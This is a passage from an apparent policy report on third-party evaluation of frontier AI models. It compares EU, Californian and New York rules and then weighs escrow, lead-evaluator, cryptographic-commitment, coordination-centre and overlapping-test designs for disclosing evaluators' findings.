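The AI Office could therefore read several evaluators' reports side by side. But the Code respects existing confidentiality obligations, so a contract between a developer and an evaluator might keep part of a report from the Office. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Office to demand information, commission its own evaluation and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use these powers against a withheld finding, the Office would first need some reason to suspect that the finding exists.

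The Code also addresses retaliation, more concretely than the open letter does. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model for monitoring after its release. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not harming users. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes cutting off an evaluator's access. It is less clear whether a developer would break the promise by not inviting a critic to test its next model before release, which is what embedded evaluators have most reason to fear.

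The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* addresses who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. The AI Office held a workshop on this question.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A developer could apparently meet the last requirement by stating that three organisations had tested the model, without reporting what each one concluded.

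A developer still takes a legal risk if it leaves out an outside finding and the omission makes its own account misleading. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty for concealment falls on the developer, which controls most redactions, but it is small. The duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

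SB 53 also requires something close to a redaction statement. When they publish documents, developers may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety. They must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike METR, they don't have to state whether their conclusions depend on the missing material. The duty covers only the developer's own documents, not an evaluator's report that the developer has redacted.

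Developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. An official could therefore read every summary without seeing an evaluator's original finding. SB 53 protects whistleblowers among a developer's safety staff, but that protection does not appear to cover an evaluator's employees.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's approach closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. It allows larger penalties than California's law, up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. That office could read all the evidence, but only if developers or evaluators have to send it the evaluators' full findings.

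### The White House Accord

As Anthropic describes the Accord's pledge to work with independent evaluators, a company could keep it by hiring one evaluator for a narrow task. Hiring an evaluator does not by itself give anyone outside the company a right to the evaluator's findings.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it could gain from stricter requirements for evaluators. The question is still fair, because a pledge to use independent evaluators means little if each company decides who is independent.

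### What each text changes

The table groups the provisions by whether they make publishing easier for evaluators, discourage concealment, or let someone read all the findings.

| Text | Lowers a disclosure cost? | Creates a concealment cost? | Creates a reader of the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Somewhat, by setting common terms | Only through reputation | No |
| Open letter | Yes, if developers accept it | Only through reputation | Gives evaluators access to boards, but nobody has to read everything |
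| Redaction statements | No | Yes, through reputation | No |
| EU Code and AI Act | Yes, mainly for tests after release | Yes, through possible fines on developers | Partly: the AI Office, subject to confidentiality |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Very little for outside evaluators | Yes, through modest penalties on developers | No |
| White House Accord, as Anthropic describes it | No | Only through reputation | No |

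Evaluators have focused on the harm disclosure can do, and American lawmakers on the harm of concealment, but neither has required anyone to read every report. This is a serious gap when a danger can be recognised only by reading two findings together. Even an evaluator fully protected from retaliation can't publish a conclusion if it hasn't seen the findings needed to draw it, and a developer can't fairly be fined for hiding a danger that nobody has recognised.

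### Objections to the whole approach

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. SB 53's requirement on outside evaluators could have the same weakness, since a developer can report that evaluators took part and change little else.

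This is an objection to poor design more than to outside evaluation. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, also signed the forum's letter, whose signatories accept that embedded evaluators should complement broader public transparency and access for other researchers. That position addresses the fear that embedding will replace other scrutiny, but a company could still use an evaluator's name to reassure people about risks the evaluator never studied.

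*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states another objection in its title. Employee-like access lets evaluators gather evidence, but the public learns nothing about a model's safety from an announcement of access. Chiodo makes a similar point to Krywko, arguing that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none and that auditors mainly need access to people. Yet working alongside those people may make an auditor reluctant to criticise them, and Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

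Apollo's claim-based design partly addresses this objection because it ties access to a question that the evaluator must answer publicly. The evaluator can also report that the evidence doesn't settle a claim. Cultural capture is harder to prevent. Embedding several organisations, as the letter recommends, might help if some worked mostly outside the company and reviewed the conclusions of those inside. The developer would have to show them the evidence behind those conclusions, which neither California's law nor New York's requires.

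## Designs for a joint release of findings

Current standards and laws leave three obstacles in place. An evaluator may lose access if it publishes an unwelcome finding, a danger may stay invisible until someone combines several evaluators' evidence, and no evaluator wants to be the first to publish. Lawyers, economists and security researchers have proposed arrangements that could help with one or more of these. Most of the proposals come from other fields and have little track record with AI evaluators.

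### Escrow

An escrow is a neutral party that holds sealed findings and releases them when an agreed condition is met. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes one for victims of sexual harassment, who often hesitate to complain first because the accused can dismiss a single accuser as a liar. A victim would deposit a complaint, and the escrow would forward it only if someone else complained about the same person.

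For AI evaluators, an escrow could work like this:

1. Before testing starts, the evaluators and the developer agree on a holder and a release condition.
2. Each evaluator deposits its findings when its tests end.
3. The holder tells nobody how many deposits it has received.
4. Once the condition is met, the holder publishes all the findings at the same moment.

In the publication game described earlier, an evaluator gained 4 if both evaluators published and lost 6 if it published alone, so it had to be at least 60% sure that the other would publish. Suppose an escrow opens only if both A and B deposit their findings. If A deposits and B doesn't, A's finding stays sealed and A gets 0, the same as for staying silent. If both deposit, each gets 4. A can't lose by depositing and may gain, so it should deposit even if it doubts that B will. Neither evaluator has to disclose first, because even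 if A deposits on Monday and B on Friday, the developer sees both findings together.

A real escrow might leak. If a lone deposit had a 5% chance of reaching the developer, A would need to be about 7% sure that B would deposit too. If an escrow required deposits from all five evaluators in a larger group, each would need to be about 51% sure that each of the others would take part, compared with 88% without an escrow.

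The same rule can suppress a finding that only one evaluator holds. Suppose A finds that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, while B, which tested only hacking, finds nothing alarming. If the escrow releases findings only when it holds two alarming ones, A's is never released. Without the escrow, A might have published it alone.

Ayres and Unkovic explored this trade-off with a simulation of professors who harass between one and four students. They had to guess the inputs, and assumed that 10% of victims would complain without an escrow. With one, 5% of those victims would switch to it, and 15% of the victims who would otherwise have stayed silent would use it. The escrow raised the average chance of an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, but about 74% of deposits never found a match. When release required three complaints instead of two, 97.1% went unmatched. For professors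 with a single victim, the escrow lowered the chance of an investigation from 10% to 9.5%. It also did slight harm overall if 70% of victims would have complained anyway.

An escrow therefore suits cases where most people stay silent and several of them have evidence against the same person. Evaluators who each hold a different part of the findings are often more like a professor's only victim, because no one else has evidence to match theirs.

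Callisto, a nonprofit, has run an escrow for reports of sexual assault at American colleges since 2015. According to its *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, 15% of the records that students entered for matching that year were matched, compared with 10% of those entered since the launch. Survivors who visited Callisto's website were six times as likely to report an assault to their college or the police as those who did not. But people who seek out such a website may already be more inclined to report, so the comparison can't show that Callisto caused the difference.

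Matching AI evaluators' deposits by model would be better than matching them by finding. Every evaluator would deposit a full report, alarming or not, and the holder would open them all on a fixed date. This would release findings made by only one evaluator, as well as pairs of findings that look harmless separately. The fixed date would stop one evaluator from keeping everything sealed by never depositing, but an evaluator that deposited alone would again be exposed. Contracts would therefore have to require every evaluator to deposit as a matter of routine.

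### How an escrow can fail

Requiring two accusers can change how the accused behaves. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, analyse someone who could commit two offences, each with its own witness, and who might retaliate against accusers. If punishment is severe and a judge convicts anyone who has probably committed at least one offence, no matter which, then in equilibrium a conviction requires two accusations, so the offender commits at most one offence. A witness who has seen an offence infers that the other witness has probably seen nothing, expects to be the only accuser, and becomes less willing to speak. The judge therefore learns little from accusations, and offences become frequent. If the judge instead considers each accusation separately, severe punishment makes accusations highly informative and offences rare.

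If an escrow released findings only after receiving two alarming ones, a developer could similarly arrange the tests so that no two evaluators were likely to have one. An evaluator that found a problem would then expect its deposit to stay sealed. This is another reason to release a serious finding even when it is the only one. Ayres and Unkovic also want depositors to keep the right to complain directly.

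An escrow for AI evaluators should also not depend on the developers it might embarrass. Callisto first worked through universities, but Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) report that it struggled to expand because universities put their reputations ahead of survivors. In October 2023, Callisto launched a national version that anyone with an American college email address could use without the college's involvement.

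An escrow arrangement would still need the developer's cooperation at the start. OpenAI's sample terms would presumably bar an evaluator from passing confidential findings to an escrow holder. Unless the developer agreed in advance to both the deposit and the release, the holder could have a sealed report it had no right to open.

Someone could also make a false deposit to discover what others had submitted. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own social media names into Callisto's system, so a counsellor checks each report before putting survivors in touch. An evaluator friendly to a developer could do the same. The escrow described in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) discourages this by revealing the identity of every depositor when deposits match, including anyone who was only probing.

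Their system also lets each depositor choose a release threshold. If three people accuse the same person with thresholds of two, three and five, no deposit opens. If a fourth person joins with a threshold of three, all the deposits open except the one with a threshold of five. Nervous evaluators could take part without holding back the others.

### A lead evaluator

An escrow can release several reports at once, but someone still has to work out what they mean together. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that a lead auditor should do this. If no single organisation has all the expertise, the lead would hire specialists or form a consortium with them, but would remain responsible for the audit's scope, conclusions and report. The process would run roughly as follows:

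1. The lead identifies the developer's safety claims and what evidence each one needs.
2. Specialists carry out the tests and send their findings to the lead.
3. The lead also obtains the findings of any security testers whom the developer hired separately, and looks for gaps between the different pieces of work.
4. The lead signs one report, which gives its conclusions and reasoning, what it left out and why, and how much confidence readers should have.

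Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice in AI, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet feasible, partly because the auditor would need to be confident that the developer had not left out anything important. A developer can switch off a safety feature in moments, and an outsider may struggle to prove that this never happened.

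A lead solves the problem of divided evidence most directly because it would see every result, including both tests in the capability-and-safeguard example. Suppose each organisation has a 70% chance of publishing an unwelcome finding, independently of the others. If revealing a danger takes two separate reports, the public learns of it 49% of the time. A lead that held both halves would raise this to 70%. But a lead could also become a bottleneck. If two evaluators each held the complete finding, at least one would publish it 91% of the time, and giving a lead the sole right to publish would lower this to 70%. Specialists should therefore keep the right to publish their own findings, or at least to dissent in the joint report.

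Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that accountability can become diluted when several organisations share an audit. A lead auditor might also put its name to an audit when a subcontractor did all the substantive work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. The main practical evidence for having a lead auditor comes from finance, where the Parmalat case shows that a lead can still accept a component auditor's conclusion too easily. In AI, METR's four-company report comes close to this design, but METR examined the evidence itself and did not have to combine other evaluators' work.

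Having a lead organisation does not reduce dependence on the developer. If the developer chooses the lead and controls its access, it can influence the whole account by pressuring that one organisation.

### Sealed commitments

Evaluators could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their results as soon as testing ends, which would make it harder for anyone to drop a finding unnoticed. A widely used algorithm called SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even a comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to create a second file with the same string.

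Publishing the fingerprint reveals nothing about the results. When the evaluator later publishes the file, anyone can run the same program on it and check that the resulting string matches the fingerprint. If somebody has altered the file in the meantime, the two strings won't match.

Before fingerprinting a file, the evaluator adds a long random number to it and reveals that number only when opening the file. Otherwise, if the whole file said either "pass" or "fail", an outsider could fingerprint both words and see which one matched. A redacted file no longer matches the fingerprint of the original, but the evaluator can avoid this problem by fingerprinting each finding separately. If it published 40 fingerprints and later opened 34 findings, readers would know that six were missing.

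This would remove some of the doubt that Dye described. Readers would also know how many results a report's writers could choose from, but people in the experiment by Farina and colleagues were not sceptical enough even when they knew that number. Somebody, such as a journalist or a regulator, would have to count the unopened findings and ask about them.

A fingerprint shows that a file has not changed, but not that it was complete or true to begin with. An evaluator that wanted to please the developer could leave out a finding before making the fingerprint. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. Readers could then compare the registered tests with the fingerprints and notice a test with no result. The evaluator should also publish the fingerprints before the developer reviews a draft, because pressure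 to remove something is most likely during that review.

Brundage and colleagues also discuss cryptographic fingerprints, but for a developer's system, so that an auditor could detect later changes to it. Fingerprinting evaluators' findings would be technically simple and cost almost nothing. The main barrier is contractual, because a developer might object even to a public count of findings. A standard such as AEF-1 could make the practice routine, so that an evaluator could ask a developer for permission without seeming suspicious of that developer in particular.

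### A coordination centre

Some flaws affect many AI systems at once. A phrasing that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models, but a researcher who reports it to one developer can't count on that developer to tell the others. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers for a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would work in four steps:

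1. A researcher sends the centre a report in a standard format, covering the affected system, how to reproduce the flaw and how often it occurs.
2. The centre works out who else needs to know, such as other developers, websites that host models, companies that build products on them, and government agencies.
3. It sends them the report and sets a period for repairs.
4. When the period ends, it informs the public.

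The last step makes publication the default. A developer that wants more time has to ask the centre for an extension, and the researcher does not have to decide each day whether to go public.

*FLARE-AI* describes a working tool for part of this process. A reporter fills in one form with six required fields, and the tool can send the report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. It was built in response to a survey of 12 existing reporting channels that found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The tool stores no reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Its effect on reporting has not yet been measured.

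Security specialists have long used coordinators for software flaws that affect many companies. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* describes a coordinator as an optional participant that helps the people who find flaws and the companies that repair them. The companies usually agree to an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret until repairs are ready. According to *Embargoes in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and the embargo lasts longer. If each party had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five parties and 64% with 50.

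CERT/CC therefore advises considering shorter embargoes for large cases. It also admits that a coordinator can hardly be fair to everyone, because the coordinator will almost certainly either miss an affected company or make companies that have finished their repairs wait for the others.

A person who finds a software flaw usually has the whole finding, and the coordinator's job is to distribute it. When AI evaluators each have only part of the evidence about a model, a coordinating centre would also have to combine what they know. If it only forwarded the capability evaluator's report and the safeguard evaluator's report, the danger would be as hard to see as before. The centre would need staff who read all the reports on each model together. It would also have to store those reports, which FLARE-AI avoids doing.

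The proposed centre also suits independent researchers better than embedded evaluators. Independent researchers can study a commercially available model without the developer's permission, whereas embedded evaluators have signed contracts governing what they may share. The centre could set a publication date for the evaluators' findings only if those contracts allowed it.

### Deliberate overlap and collusion

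If two evaluators test the same thing, each knows that the other may expose an omission. Overlap also catches honest mistakes. If each evaluator notices a flaw 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one notices it 91% of the time. The gain is smaller if both use the same methods, because they tend to miss the same flaws.

In an overlapping test, a body independent of the developer could secretly select some tests and give them to a second team, with the same version of the model and the same access as the first. Both teams would publish fingerprints of their results before seeing each other's, so that neither could adjust its answer afterwards. They would then compare results and publicly explain any differences. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a separate auditor repeat some audits.

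Two evaluators who depend on the same developer may still both stay silent. Suppose they find the same problem, and each would lose access worth 6 by publishing it. An evaluator that hides the problem loses reputation worth 10 if the other publishes, and nothing if the other hides it too. Each will therefore publish if it expects the other to publish, since losing 6 is better than losing 10, and hide the problem if it expects the other to hide it. Both prefer the outcome in which neither publishes, and they may reach it without discussing it.

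*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) analyzes deliberate collusion of this kind, using a supervisor whom a worker can bribe to hide evidence from their employer. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to reveal the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. For an evaluator, the prospect of future access to a developer's models can have the same effect as a bribe. In the example, if an independent fund paid more than 6 to an evaluator that alone reported a real problem, publishing would be worthwhile even if the other evaluator kept quiet. A third team would have to confirm the problem, or the reward would encourage false alarms.

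*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) studies how an external auditor can check an internal auditor who might collude with managers. For AI, a government institute that doesn't need a developer's goodwill would probably be a better second tester than another evaluator that hopes the same developer will invite it to test the next model.

The best practical evidence for having evaluators repeat each other's tests comes from re-measurement in the Gujarat pollution audits, though the researchers introduced central payment and other changes at the same time. Repeating tests would be harder to justify in AI, because few teams can do the most specialised ones, and a team that repeats another's work leaves something else untested. It makes most sense for the few results on which the overall safety conclusion depends.

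### The danger of putting everything in one place

One objection to an escrow, a lead evaluator or a coordination centre is that it would collect secrets now scattered among several organisations. A thief who broke in could find methods for defeating safeguards, instructions for causing harm, and details of how several companies train their models. A developer or government that wanted to suppress a finding would also know where to apply pressure. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger recognise this problem in Callisto, whose role as a central mediator puts the system under strong pressure.

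Ordinary precautions can reduce the risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing several from other industries, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents on site. Pressure is harder to deal with, but one escrow can have several holders. Arun and colleagues designed a system that splits each deposit cryptographically among several organisations, so that nobody can read it without the cooperation of at least half of them. If the holders were in different countries, a developer or government would have to influence many of them at once. The researchers' prototype was fast enough for typical use, but a prototype can't show how well the holders would resist real pressure.

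Brundage and colleagues also mention the precaution of dividing the most sensitive information among different auditors. This protects secrets but recreates the original problem, because each auditor sees only part of the information. Someone would still have to combine the conclusions, even if nobody outside the developer saw all the underlying details.

The most useful reply to the objection is that different readers need different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, in which the developer's board, its relevant executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions until a standards body could take over.

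Tiering can also make the pool itself less dangerous. The team that finds the exact phrasing that defeats a safeguard can keep it private, because a lead evaluator can see that a capability and a weak safeguard combine into a serious risk without knowing that phrasing. As with public reports, this works less well for trade secrets.

Unequal detail may also affect what a developer fixes. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study an auditor who publishes some statistics less precisely than others to protect people's privacy. In one calculation, a system can cause three kinds of harm, and the first matters three times as much as each of the others. When the auditor treats all three equally, the developer puts equal effort into reducing each. When the auditor gives the first more precision and follow-up, the developer puts nearly eight times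 as much effort into it as into each of the others, and total harm, weighted by importance, falls by about 5%.

That result depends on the auditor making the most important harm the easiest to see. Tiered disclosure of AI findings could do the opposite, because the public would get the least detail about subjects such as biological weapons. A developer that cared mainly about public criticism might then work harder on less serious problems. The readers of the full report would therefore need the power to make the developer fix problems the public can't see.

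### How the designs compare

Combined, the designs could offset some of each other's weaknesses. Evaluators could register their tests and publish fingerprints of the results before the developer reviewed anything. A lead evaluator could then read all the findings, while an escrow agent kept a copy to release on a fixed date if no joint report appeared. A second team could repeat the most important tests. This would still require contracts that let evaluators deposit and share their findings, and a source of access or funding that the developer does not control.

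In the table, "tested" means people have used the design in practice or in an experiment, though not with several evaluators of one AI model. "Argued" means published theory or a detailed proposal supports the design. "Untried" means the design could plausibly help but has neither kind of support for this purpose.

| Design | Losing access after an unwelcome report | Evidence divided into slices | Reluctance to publish first |
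|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Argued: protects a lone depositor, but only until release | Untried: would need to open every report on a model | Tested for sexual assault reports, without a controlled comparison |
| Lead evaluator | No help, and possibly harmful if the developer chooses the lead | Tested in finance, argued for AI | Argued: specialists report to the lead and not directly to the public |
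| Sealed commitments | Untried: would make hiding a finding costlier | Untried: would show that a piece is missing, but not what it means | Little help |
| Coordination centre | Argued, mainly for independent researchers | Untried: would need staff to read reports together | Tested for software flaws, argued for AI |
| Deliberate overlap | Tested in pollution audits, as part of a package | Little help unless both teams test the whole danger | Untried: could help, but evaluators might settle on shared silence |
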